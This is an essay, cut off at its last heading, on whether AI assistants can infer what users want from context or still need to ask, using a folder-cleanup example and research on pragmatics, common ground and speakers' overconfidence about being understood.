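# How far AI assistants can infer what users want from context, and when they still need to ask

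## What users say, what they want, and what context might supply

AI assistants are computer systems that carry out requests made in ordinary language. Many began as chatbots that answered questions, and they now also edit files, send messages and book travel. Users describe these tasks in far fewer words than a full description would take. An assistant can work out the missing details from what it already has access to, such as earlier conversations or the user's files, or it can ask the user.

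An assistant that guesses wrong can do irreversible damage, but one that asks makes the user do some of the work they were trying to delegate. How far guessing can replace asking is partly an engineering question and partly an older question in philosophy, linguistics and psychology about how people infer what someone wants from a few words.

Suppose a user shares a folder with an assistant and writes, "Clear out the old drafts before Friday's release." The folder holds a dozen versions of the text of a short book, some months old, along with the final text, the cover, and an alternative cover that the team did not pick. The user does not mention promising a colleague by phone last week to keep one of the early drafts, which has a chapter that the team later cut and the colleague hopes to reuse.

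### Words, meaning and wants

A reader with only a dictionary and a grammar learns that somebody should remove some earlier versions of something before a release on a Friday. The reader cannot tell which folder or which Friday is meant, how old a version must be to count as "old", or whether "clear out" means deleting the files or moving them elsewhere.

The user means something much more definite by the sentence, namely the superseded versions of this book, in this folder, before the release in a few days' time. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) built a theory of communication on the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* illustrates it with "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally a question about ability but which the speaker means as a request. John Stuart Mill had noticed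 the same gap in the 1860s. If someone says he saw some of your children today, you will probably conclude that he did not see them all. "Some" does not rule out "all", but he would most likely have said "all" if he had known it to be true. The chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, which discusses Mill's example, calls this distinction perhaps the most basic one in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in particular situations.

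The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes Grice's test for separating what a sentence means from what a speaker implies by it. If the speaker can cancel an implication by adding a few words, the implication was not part of the sentence's meaning. The user could add "but don't delete anything, just move them to the archive" without contradiction. So if the user did mean deletion, the assistant would have to infer that from something other than the words alone.

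What the user wants done goes beyond the speaker's meaning, which covers only what the speaker intends the listener to understand from the utterance. When the user typed the request, they weren't trying to convey the promise to the colleague and may not have been thinking of it at all, but the user certainly wants that draft kept. Here, *intent* means what the user wants done, including conditions the user holds but did not state. An assistant can therefore interpret a request perfectly and still do the wrong thing by breaking a condition the user wasn't trying to communicate.

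*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly distinguishes between a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", or unstated standards. The immediate desire is the outcome the user is asking for, which the model should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. A final goal is the purpose behind the request, such as getting the whole program to work when the user has asked about one bug. An example of a background standard is a programmer's expectation that the model will not switch to another programming language.

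In the folder example, the user's immediate desire is for the old drafts to be gone by Friday, and the final goal may be to prevent anyone from sending the wrong version to the printer. A background standard might be that the remaining files keep their names. Askell and colleagues add that users might not mention such standards even when asked to spell out their final goals, so asking may not always work better than inferring from context. An open question like "What are you trying to achieve?" would probably not lead the user to mention file names, but an assistant that knew how the team works might keep the names without being told.

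### Context, grounding and repair

*Context* means everything the assistant can see besides the request: earlier turns of the conversation, files, stored memory and records of past behaviour. *Context modelling* means using context to estimate intent without asking the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, calls on the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to draw on contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history where it has them.

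A *clarifying question* is a question the assistant asks about the request before acting on it. It can simply ask the user to correct the assistant's assumptions. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, three hotel nights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before booking. The assistant relies mostly on context modelling and uses the question only to check the result.

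The remaining terms come from research on human conversation. *Audience design* means fitting what one says to what a particular listener knows. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argue that speakers do this with every utterance and that listeners rely on it, assuming that the speaker chose words they could understand given what they know. The user wrote "the old drafts" and "Friday's release" because the assistant has the folder and, presumably, the calendar. The user would have written a longer note to a temporary worker on their first day. To the extent that users do this well, what they leave out is a clue, because they leave out what they think the assistant can fill in.

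*Common ground* is what two partners both take to be shared, each knowing that the other does too. The promise about the early draft is common ground between the user and the colleague, but not with the assistant. *Grounding* is how partners establish that something said has been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use a recorded exchange to show why it is needed. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had succeeded in asking his question only once both of them could believe that she had understood it.

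Barbara's "have a car?" is also an example of *repair*, in which people signal and correct trouble in hearing or understanding. Repair depends on somebody noticing the trouble. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico's silly reply immediately shows Groucho what went wrong. If an assistant misunderstands a request and silently deletes a file, the user gets no such sign until somebody looks for the file.

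Understanding is never perfect, so conversation partners aim for enough shared certainty for the purpose at hand, a threshold Clark and Brennan call the *grounding criterion*. Listing the old drafts requires little certainty because a mistake wastes only a few seconds, but deleting them requires more. The *Model Spec* takes a similar approach when a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. Although the instruction is fairly explicit, the recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails rather than delete them, so that the user can get them back.

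### Three kinds of missing information

Context can supply some of what the request leaves out. File dates show which drafts are old, and the calendar shows which Friday the user has in mind. If the user moved superseded files to an archive folder before each of the last three releases, that is decent evidence of what they mean by "clear out". An assistant can still overlook or misread this information. For example, a draft with a recent modification date may be an old one that somebody opened and saved by accident.

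But only the user can tell the assistant about the promise to the colleague. The user made it by phone, and nothing in the folder records it. Better reasoning about the files would not reveal it, because the early draft looks just like the other early drafts. So the assistant has no particular reason to be unsure about that file. It could only ask a general question, such as whether the user wants to keep any of the drafts, and hope that this reminds the user of the promise.

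Whether information is private in this sense depends on what the assistant can see. If the colleague had followed up with a thank-you email and the assistant had access to the inbox, it could have inferred the promise. Wider access makes some private information recoverable from context, which is much of the appeal of giving assistants more of it.

The files cannot show what to do with the alternative cover, because the user has never considered whether a rejected cover design counts as a draft. Asking would prompt the user to decide. If the assistant discards or keeps the cover without asking, it makes a small decision on the user's behalf, which raises the issue of who has the authority to decide when the user has not.

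An assistant may find it hard to tell these cases apart during the task, because in each one it has a request, some files, and a plausible reading of the request. The *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, pursuing the wrong objective because it misunderstood. That mistake is obvious. It is harder to notice when an assistant correctly deletes eleven drafts but breaches a promise by deleting the twelfth, because the logs look like a record of good work.

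### The argument that enough context makes asking unnecessary

Several companies are building assistants meant to need fewer instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this goal at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia in May 2025. Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* summarises it as a service that remembers your entire life's context. According to BusinessGhana's *Sam Altman's goal for ChatGPT to remember your whole life*, his ideal was a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context" (tokens are the word fragments that such models process). That context would include every conversation, book and email from a person's life.

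OpenAI then launched a product in that direction, its "dots", in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents "built to handle everything", and Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, reported that OpenAI means them to compete with Meta's assistant, Muse. By December, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI was promising assistants that learn what matters to their users and "find ways to help before you ask".

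Behind such promises one can reconstruct an argument with four premises:

1. The user has a settled want before asking.
2. The want leaves traces that the assistant can see.
3. The assistant can read those traces reliably.
4. A correct guess is all the user needs.

So, with enough context, asking is unnecessary.

If the first three premises hold, the assistant can guess correctly what the user wants. According to the fourth, the user loses nothing if the assistant silently acts on that guess. If any premise fails, the argument fails, though perhaps only for some requests. An assistant that guesses wrong today does not refute the argument, because the argument only covers guesses made "with enough context" and a defender can reply that the assistant had too little. Convincing evidence has to come from cases where the guesser already knows a great deal.

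The idea that users have a settled want before they ask fits how requests usually come about. The user in the example wanted a tidy folder before typing anything. Some requests need almost no words. The *Model Spec* mentions users who paste in only an error message, hoping for an explanation. Tastes also carry over from one task to the next, so someone who has booked non-stop flights for years presumably wants one for a trip they have not yet begun to plan. On this view, a request is a partial description of a complete want, and the assistant's job is to infer the rest. The case of the alternative cover does not fit this view, and how widely the view applies depends on how common such cases are.

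A large part of working life now leaves traces in files, calendars and messages. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, says that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is more guarded, conceding that an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation". A defender of the argument can take that as a description of an assistant with too little context, which more apps and longer memory would fix, though it is less obvious that they would also capture a phone call.

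It seems plausible that an assistant could read the traces reliably, because people do it all the time. People asked at dinner if they can pass the salt will pass it, and a good secretary knows which meetings can move. But in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how AI companies market stored memory, Gaertner (2026) writes that a memory log holds less of what you said than of "what a system decided you meant". If he is right, some of the traces that an assistant consults are its own earlier guesses, and a mistaken guess could pass for evidence about the user. The essay interprets marketing material and does not measure how often this happens.

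The last premise, that a question adds nothing if the right files are gone by Friday and the right one is still there, can seem obvious. Asking also has drawbacks. The *Model Spec* warns that requiring confirmation for every step would often be impractical, and that asking for approval of trivial actions could train users to approve everything without looking. Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful response is never automatically a safe one. Still, even OpenAI's own advertising does not fully apply this premise. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It has almost certainly guessed correctly that the user would like the money back, but it starts the refund request only once the user approves.

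## Common ground: knowledge both sides know they share

To test whether a correct guess is all the user needs, suppose the assistant now has the fact it lacked before. It can search the user's inbox and has read an email from the colleague thanking the user for keeping the early draft. It deletes eleven drafts and keeps the twelfth, as the user would have wanted, but the user doesn't know that the assistant has seen the email.

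Two people can both know something without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with two ways of sending the same news. In one, Betty sends Fred and Barney separate emails saying she will be in town tomorrow. In the other, she sends one email to both. Both men know she is coming either way, but only the joint email tells each of them that the other knows. After the joint email, Fred could ask Barney "Shall we pick her up?" and expect to be understood, whereas after the separate emails he would have to explain. Even when an assistant has an accurate private model of its user, the two are in the same position as Fred and Barney after the separate emails.

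### Levels of knowing

The strictest definition of common ground, which the philosopher Stephen Schiffer gave in 1972 under the name *mutual knowledge*, builds it up in levels. Let *p* be any statement, such as "the user promised to keep the early draft". Two people, A and B, mutually know that *p* if:

1. A knows that *p*, and B knows that *p*.
2. A knows that B knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that *p*.
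3. A knows that B knows that A knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that B knows that *p*.

The list is infinite. In the drafts example, level 1 holds, but only half of level 2 does. The assistant knows that the user knows about the promise, but the user doesn't know that the assistant knows about it.

Two levels of knowledge, where one person knows something and knows that the other knows it too, are not always enough in practice. Clark and Marshall show this in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) with a series of stories about a Marx Brothers festival. In one, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy that night, and they talk about it. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*, and Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later picks up the same paper and recognises Bob's circle around the correction. She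 now knows the right film and knows that Bob knows it, but she realises that he has no way of knowing she has seen the correction. If she asks him, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*.

Adding another level of knowledge does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann marks the correction herself and then watches, unnoticed, as Bob finds her mark. She now knows that Bob knows that she knows. But Bob does not realise that she saw him, so he may reason that she expects him to think of the old film. In the next story, Bob secretly watches Ann find his mark, and Ann sees him in a mirror. Clark and Marshall use a general method to construct these stories. They take the last level of knowledge Ann has secured, consider Bob's side, and invent a situation in which he lacks the matching piece of knowledge.

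This leads to what they call the mutual knowledge paradox. If Ann has to check every level before she can safely say "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", and each check takes a little time, she will never finish, yet people produce such phrases in a second or two. Stopping after a few levels does not help much. In a later entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Herbert Clark counts the propositions in the first four levels. For two people there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30, for four people 340, and for a guide with nine tourists over 11,000. Evidence from children also counts against the idea that people work through the levels. In one experiment that Clark and Marshall cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe a thought with the structure of Ann's third level, though much younger children often use phrases like "the dog" appropriately.

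### Grounds for assuming shared knowledge

Clark and Marshall's answer is that people look for a single piece of evidence that supports all the levels at once. If Ann and Bob had read the correction together, Ann would have no need to reason about what Bob thinks she thinks. They adapt a scheme from the philosopher David Lewis, in which A and B mutually know that *p* if there is some state of affairs G such that:

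1. Both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both that each has reason to believe that G holds.
3. G indicates to both that *p*.

Clark and Marshall's example of G is two people facing each other across a table with a candle between them, each seeing the other look at it. Either could work out as many levels as they liked, so neither has to work out any. The inference still assumes that both people are rational and are paying attention at the same time. Weaker evidence needs stronger assumptions, and Clark and Marshall sort the usual grounds by the assumptions they need.

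| Ground | What a person must assume | An instance in the drafts example |
|---|---|---|
| Community membership | Both belong to the community, and everyone in it knows the fact | Books have covers, and a release uses the final text |
| Physical copresence | Both attend to the thing at the same time, and both are rational | The user and the assistant are working in the same open folder |
| Linguistic copresence | As above, and the listener understood the mention and can recall or find it | The user named the release earlier in the conversation |
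| Indirect copresence | The listener also connects the thing with something already present or mentioned | "The cover", once the book has come up |

The thank-you email fits none of these. The user did not see the assistant read it, and neither of them has mentioned it. Connecting the inbox gives the user some reason to think the assistant knows what is in it, but that reason seems to me too weak to rely on. When two people sit at a table with a candle on it, each can easily assume the other is paying attention. An inbox may hold thousands of messages, and the user cannot see which ones the assistant opened or what it concluded from them. Giving an assistant access to something only makes it possible for that thing to become common ground.

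Community membership is also an unreliable basis for common ground with a chatbot. Clark argues in an encyclopedia entry that chatbots belong to no profession, home town or faith, so a nuclear physicist talking to one will wonder whether leptons are a safe topic. Today's assistants can discuss leptons, but the physicist has difficulty knowing that beforehand, and giving the assistant more knowledge does not solve this. Clark also argues that chatbots lack the biographical memories that people use to build personal common ground. Stored memory weakens that point, since an assistant can now keep a record of its work with the user, but the record only helps a user who knows roughly what is in it.

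Users seem to start with different assumptions about what a chatbot shares with them. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025), 32 native speakers of Hungarian talked to a chatbot in English on three consecutive days. Their initial assumptions differed, and over the 96 conversations they changed how they opened and closed them, how direct they were and how they dealt with trouble. The chats were open-ended and had nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence about delegated work, but they suggest that people have to discover what such a system shares with them.

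### The formal and experimental traditions

Clark and Marshall asked how people establish common ground in real time. Philosophers and theoretical linguists have mostly asked instead what common ground has to be for conversation to make sense. The central figure is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who traces the term to lectures by Grice, who used it without defining it (Stalnaker 2002).

In Stalnaker's model, the common ground of a conversation is the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that fit what the participants take for granted. An assertion, if the others accept it, removes the worlds in which it is false. If an assistant reads in an email that the user promised to keep the March draft, it can rule out the worlds without that promise for itself, but they remain in the common ground until someone mentions the promise. If the assistant then writes "I saw that you promised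 to keep the March draft" and the user doesn't object, those worlds are removed from the common ground too.

The set of worlds alone cannot express that difference. The same set could represent what two people hold in common or what they merely both happen to believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. So Stalnaker adds a condition on attitudes, defining common ground as what the participants mutually *accept*. To accept something is to treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation. People usually accept what they believe, but they can also accept a working assumption. In the London trip example, if the user doesn't object to the budget that the assistant assumed, they can both plan around it even if neither is sure of the figure.

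Stalnaker uses the standard logic of belief, in which people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so anyone who believes anything believes Pythagoras's theorem. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry treats this as a reason to doubt that real common ground consists of infinitely many beliefs. It gives little weight to the worry about endless checking, since a short formula can represent all the levels at once, and considers it a harder problem whether anyone could actually have all those beliefs. Lewis's version avoids that problem because it is defined in terms of reasons to believe. A shared candle, or a sentence said openly, can give two people reason to believe every level, while they form actual beliefs about only the first few.

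Rubio-Fernandez and Harris (2026) review both traditions in *Common ground*. In their view, the formal tradition has built increasingly sophisticated models to cover more phenomena, while the psycholinguistic tradition has studied a narrower range and produced more realistic theories of how people select and represent background information. They want to reunite the two by dropping the search for a single mechanism. They propose that people have several ways of keeping track of shared information, and that which one they use depends on the situation, the kind of information and the mental effort involved. That seems sensible, but experiments can test such a theory only if it predicts when each mechanism will operate.

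Experimenters have also had trouble isolating common ground. When a speaker adjusts to what a listener knows, the reason could be the listener's knowledge itself or the fact that the two share it. To tell these apart, *Unconfounding Common Ground* proposes that an experiment must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. This criterion works just as well for testing the fourth premise. The assistant would get the same email and make the same correct guess in both cases, and the only difference would be whether the user knows that the assistant knows.

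### How much ordinary memory can do

Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, argue that people keep track of what they share mostly through ordinary memory. Seeing or hearing a friend automatically brings to mind the people and events a speaker associates with that friend, and the speaker talks about them as shared without checking. Clark and Marshall had suggested that people keep a kind of diary of events they experienced with others, and search it when they need to refer to something. Horton and Gerrig doubt that anyone keeps such a diary. If five friends are talking and one announces that she is quitting her job, each would have to tag the news with a note of who else was there and had understood it.

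Audience design can be separated into judging whether the listener shares a piece of information and choosing words in light of that judgment. Misjudging what the listener knows leads to the question "Who is Jessica?", while choosing the wrong words leads to "Which Jessica?"

Horton and Gerrig's evidence comes from 40 ten-minute transcripts of telephone calls between friends and relatives. Most new topics come up without visible effort, but the speakers also make the kind of error the theory predicts. One says she told her friend about the shampoo, then immediately asks whether she did, when in fact she had not. Another cannot remember whether she has mentioned her newest child, and a third cannot work out where the news of a couple's marriage troubles came from. Among more than 200 expressions that introduced a person into the conversation, Horton and Gerrig found only four wording errors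 involving names. They caution that listeners may have let many vague references pass, and that transcripts cannot show whether a fluent remark came from automatic memory or from planning a few seconds earlier.

I find Horton and Gerrig's account of the mechanism persuasive, at least for friends on the telephone. But common ground still differs from one-sided knowledge, and a speaker who asks "Did I tell you?" is trying to find out which of the two they have. The account also suggests how users could wrongly assume common ground with an assistant. Horton and Gerrig expect people to confuse members of a close group when recalling whom they told something. A user who has worked on the book for months with both the colleague and the assistant could easily feel that they had told the assistant about the promise too, and so leave it out of the request.

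### A correct guess that the user cannot see

In the example of the twelve drafts, the assistant finishes and reports, "I've deleted the old drafts and kept the one you still need." It means the promised draft. The user believes that the assistant doesn't know about the promise, so they take "the one you still need" to mean the final text and conclude that the promised draft is gone. They then write to the colleague to apologise. The assistant is in the same position as Ann when she asks about the Roxy. It acted correctly and its report was true, but the user is now wrong about both what it did and what it meant.

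Saying nothing is no better. The user opens the folder on Thursday, finds one old draft among the final files and assumes it was left there by mistake. If the user has forgotten the promise, they are likely to delete the draft.

Guessing silently also causes problems with the next request. Suppose the user remembers the promise and is pleased to find the draft still there, but can't tell whether the assistant was lucky or knows about such things. A user who puts it down to luck will spell out every condition next time, including many the assistant already has, and so lose much of the benefit of context modelling. A user who decides that the assistant knows will leave the next promise unsaid. If that promise was also made by phone, and nobody sent a thank-you email, the assistant will delete the draft. Dombi and colleagues describe a related human tendency, the "common ground fallacy", in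 which speakers who assume a great deal of common ground see no need to adapt what they say to the listener. I think an assistant that silently guesses right would encourage this fallacy.

The user also cannot tell what needs checking. Suppose the colleague calls on Wednesday to say she wants a different draft after all. If the user knew that the assistant was relying on the colleague's email, they would realize that the assistant needed to hear about the change. Without knowing that, they have no reason to mention it, and the assistant keeps acting on a guess that was correct on Tuesday but no longer is.

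So the fourth premise fails here, even though the first three hold and the guess is right. The assistant could have supplied the missing information without asking a question, by telling the user, "I kept the March draft because your colleague's email thanks you for saving it." This tells the user that the assistant knows about the promise and why it acted on it. The user still has to read and understand the sentence, and how much confirmation the assistant should wait for depends on the grounding criterion.

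A defender of the premise can object that all this concerns a continuing relationship, and that a one-off request needs only a correct act. Someone who asks a stranger to hold a door doesn't care how the stranger understands them. Clark's encyclopedia entry gives examples of one-way communication that works well, such as recorded announcements asking passengers to stand clear of the doors. I think the objection is right for many requests to assistants. If a user asks an assistant to rotate a photograph and it works out from the faces which way is up, the user can see at a glance that the result is correct, and nothing later depends on how the assistant knew. The same is true when the assistant works out which Friday the user meant, as long as the right date appears in the result.

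The objection is weaker when the user cannot see that the act was correct. Even if the user never gives the assistant another task, the folder with eleven missing drafts looks the same whether the assistant knew about the promise or overlooked a file, and the promise is kept only if the user leaves the twelfth draft alone. The objection also fits poorly with how companies present these products. If an assistant learns about its user over time, as OpenAI says its dots do, few requests are one-off, because the user learns from each result how much to say next time.

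## Audience design: how well people fit requests to a listener

The argument's second premise is that what a user wants leaves traces the assistant can see. Most traces are by-products, like file dates and old emails, but the user makes the request on purpose, and even what it leaves out can be informative. If users always mentioned what an assistant could not find out for itself, a request that did not mention a promise would be good evidence that the user had not made one. So the premise depends partly on how well people judge what a particular listener needs to hear.

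### What a listener can conclude from good design

Clark and Murphy imagine Anne telling Pierre something about "the man you met yesterday". Pierre met many people yesterday, but he and Anne both know about only one of those meetings, the one with Jacques. He reasons that she would not have used that phrase unless she thought he could easily tell whom she meant, so she must mean Jacques. He starts from what Clark and Murphy call the *design assumption*, that the speaker has good reason to believe this listener can readily find the one intended meaning from their common ground.

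In one experiment, a researcher walked up to students at Stanford and handed them a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then the US president, standing next to his budget director, David Stockman. People in a separate survey had assumed that everyone knew Reagan but not Stockman. When the researcher asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students answered that it was Reagan and never considered that he might mean Stockman. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 students thought he meant Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", so the students must have relied on how much the researcher seemed to expect them to know.

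Listeners draw similar conclusions from how much detail a request contains. Clark and Murphy point out that "Sit in the desk chair" sounds odd in a room with only one chair, because the extra word suggests there is another chair to avoid. In the folder example, "old drafts" suggests that some drafts are not old. The request also mentions no exception. An assistant that assumes the user fitted the request to it would conclude that the user either wants no exception or expects the assistant to see it in the files, but in this case both conclusions are wrong.

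### How speakers adapt

People can fit their words to a listener quite well when the listener answers back. In *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices*, Isaacs and Clark (1987) had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York City landmarks by talking about them. Some knew the city and some did not. Partners soon worked out how much the other knew and adjusted. Two people who knew the city could just name a landmark, but someone talking to a novice would describe what the picture showed, and novices picked up some of the names as they talked. Much of the adjustment came from the conversation, since a speaker who hears "which one's that?" knows immediately that the name was not enough.

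Until a listener replies, a speaker has to judge alone what the listener will understand. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, conclude that people plan their first wording from their own point of view and then check it for anything the listener could not follow. In their experiment, speakers described a shape on a screen that also showed a second shape, which in some cases the listener could not see. Calling a circle "small" helps only a listener who can see a larger one. Speakers with enough time relied less on such comparisons when the second shape was hidden from the listener, but speakers who had to start quickly did not.

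This is a problem for hurried requests, and people often delegate because they are short of time. But someone typing to an assistant, unlike a speaker, can reread the message before sending it. Rereading helps only if people can spot the problems in their own wording.

### Overestimating how much gets through

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) tested how well speakers can judge whether a listener has understood them. In each of 40 pairs, one person read out 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", while trying to convey a particular meaning. The listener guessed the meaning, and the speaker estimated whether the listener had got it. According to the Chicago Maroon, speakers thought listeners had understood 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the sentences.

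The speakers' errors were lopsided, although those averages make speakers look only a little too optimistic. Two more figures in Schonwald's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* imply that speakers took 46% of the misunderstood sentences for successes, even though they knew that every sentence was ambiguous, but took only 12% of the understood ones for failures. (Schonwald describes the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but that does not fit the other totals.)

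Speakers overestimate how often they are understood partly because they know what they mean and cannot imagine not knowing it, but something about speaking must also add to their confidence. Keysar and Henly played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people and told them the intended meanings. These people estimated that the listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true rate. They knew the intended meanings as well as the speakers did, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the speakers' overestimates. Keysar thinks that speakers overestimate how much their own pauses and stresses clarify their meaning. Schonwald reports that speakers overestimated less with ambiguous words like "letter", which no tone of voice can clear up, and this supports Keysar's explanation.

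The presence of a listener may also matter. In *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness*, Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010) had people read ambiguous sentences with or without a listener. People overestimated how well they had communicated only when a listener was there. It is unclear which condition is closer to typing a request to an assistant, though a chat window that replies in full sentences probably feels more like a listener than a search box does.

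People are also overconfident about communication in writing, where there is no tone of voice. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) describes research by Kruger and colleagues (2005) on sarcasm in e-mail. The writers could "hear" the sarcasm in their own messages and thought it was obvious, while the recipients overestimated how well they had picked it up. The recipients' mistake is important because it could not have come from already knowing what the writer meant.

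Knowing the other person well seems to make speakers more confident without making them much clearer. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) seated two couples in a circle, facing away from each other. Each person read out ten phrases, each with four possible meanings, and the other three guessed which one the speaker meant. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express concern, suspicion of an affair, annoyance at lateness or a playful guess about a surprise party. Among 24 married couples, together for 14.4 years on average, speakers expected their spouse to do better than the strangers, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 10, speakers' confidence that they had been understood averaged 6.27 for spouses and 5.00 for strangers, and neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence correlated with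 accuracy. In a similar study with 60 students, friends did only marginally better than strangers.

Savitsky and colleagues argue that people watch for differences in point of view with a stranger but are less careful with a friend. They accept that closeness can help in narrow areas of shared work, such as a chef's with a sous-chef, and that friends may feel freer to ask when they are confused. A user who has worked on a book with an assistant for months may well have the same advantage when asking about chapter order. The promise to the colleague is outside that shared work, so the same sense of closeness would be misleading there.

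### Listeners who think they understood

Listeners can also be overconfident, which makes them less likely to catch misunderstandings that the speaker has missed. Lau and colleagues tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back and used 12 ambiguous phrases. Each phrase had four possible meanings, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time but thought they had done so 85% of the time. In 61% of cases, the speaker and listener both believed the phrase had been understood. They were both wrong in 48% of those cases, and so would have had no reason to check.

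Lau and colleagues then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans could read the phrase and its four possible meanings in English, and they guessed the intended meaning from the speaker's voice. They were right 35% of the time and thought they were right 65% of the time. The speakers knew that these listeners didn't understand Chinese and lowered their estimate of how often they would be understood, but it was still too high.

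*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) found that people who catch some of the words are worse at judging how much they are missing than people who catch almost none. Italian listeners guessed intentions better in Spanish than in a Chinese dialect, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Native Mandarin speakers were about equally accurate with Spanish and a Chinese dialect from Northern Jiangsu, but overestimated themselves more with the dialect, which sounded closer to their own language.

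| Study | Listeners and language | Correct guesses | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Mandarin speakers hearing Mandarin | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Lau and colleagues | Americans hearing Mandarin | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Ren and colleagues | Spaniards hearing Spanish | 42% | not asked | 89% |
| Ren and colleagues | Italians hearing Spanish | 40% | not asked | 80% |
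| Ren and colleagues | Italians hearing Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | not asked | 54% |
| Ren and colleagues | Mandarin speakers hearing Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | not asked | 83% |
| Ren and colleagues | Mandarin speakers hearing Spanish | 32% | not asked | 77% |

### Do artificial sentences exaggerate the problem?

In everyday life, the situation settles most of the meaning of "What have you been up to?", because the listener knows whether it comes from a spouse who has been waiting for half an hour or an old friend at a party. In the study, an experimenter picked the meaning at random. The linguist Bob Ladd made a similar point in a comment under Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*. He wrote that listeners had only tone of voice and similar cues to go on, and that other studies had already shown that people interpret such cues only a little better than chance.

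This objection holds for the accuracy figures. The experiments removed the kind of context an assistant would use, so a score of 44% is almost no guide to how often an assistant could work out a request from a folder and a calendar. The objection weakens the finding about confidence less, because the participants knew the context was missing and were still confident.

A more serious complication, which Ren and colleagues note, is that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, partly because someone who scores 42% has more room to guess too high than too low. If ordinary requests are much easier to understand than these phrases, people might judge them quite accurately, or even be too pessimistic. But difficulty does not explain all of the overestimation, since the Italians overestimated more with Spanish, which they found easier, and the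 married speakers expected more of their spouses than of strangers when the two did about equally well.

Because their participants could not take turns or ask questions, Lau and colleagues consider their results directly relevant to one-way messages such as e-mails, notes and voicemails, but only tentatively relevant to conversation, where people can notice and repair mistakes. A user's request to an assistant is also a one-way message if the assistant does the job without replying first.

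Lau and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues (2010) of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the departing and arriving interns differed on which information was most important. The interns still thought the handovers had gone well. They were trained and talking face to face, and the stakes were high, so it is hard to blame the result on an artificial task. But the study measured agreement about priorities, and an arriving intern could have heard and remembered a fact without ranking it first.

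Speakers can also have good reason to leave things out. Imagining what someone else can see takes effort, and partners can share that effort. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins et al., 2021) applies this view to situations in which two people see different things, and argues that speakers help listeners allow for the difference. On this view, a speaker should say more when the listener is likely to go wrong, and can say less when the listener can easily fill the gap. The user who writes "old drafts" without a cut-off date may be leaving it out for this reason, since the assistant can read the dates faster than the user can type one.

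That seems to explain much everyday brevity well, and it means that not every omission is an error. But to divide the work sensibly, speakers need a fair estimate of what the listener will manage, and the experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate this. They also need to have thought of the detail they are leaving out. The user who left out the cut-off date reasonably relied on the assistant to fill it in, but the user who left out the promise may not have thought of it at all.

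### What people leave out when they write to a language model

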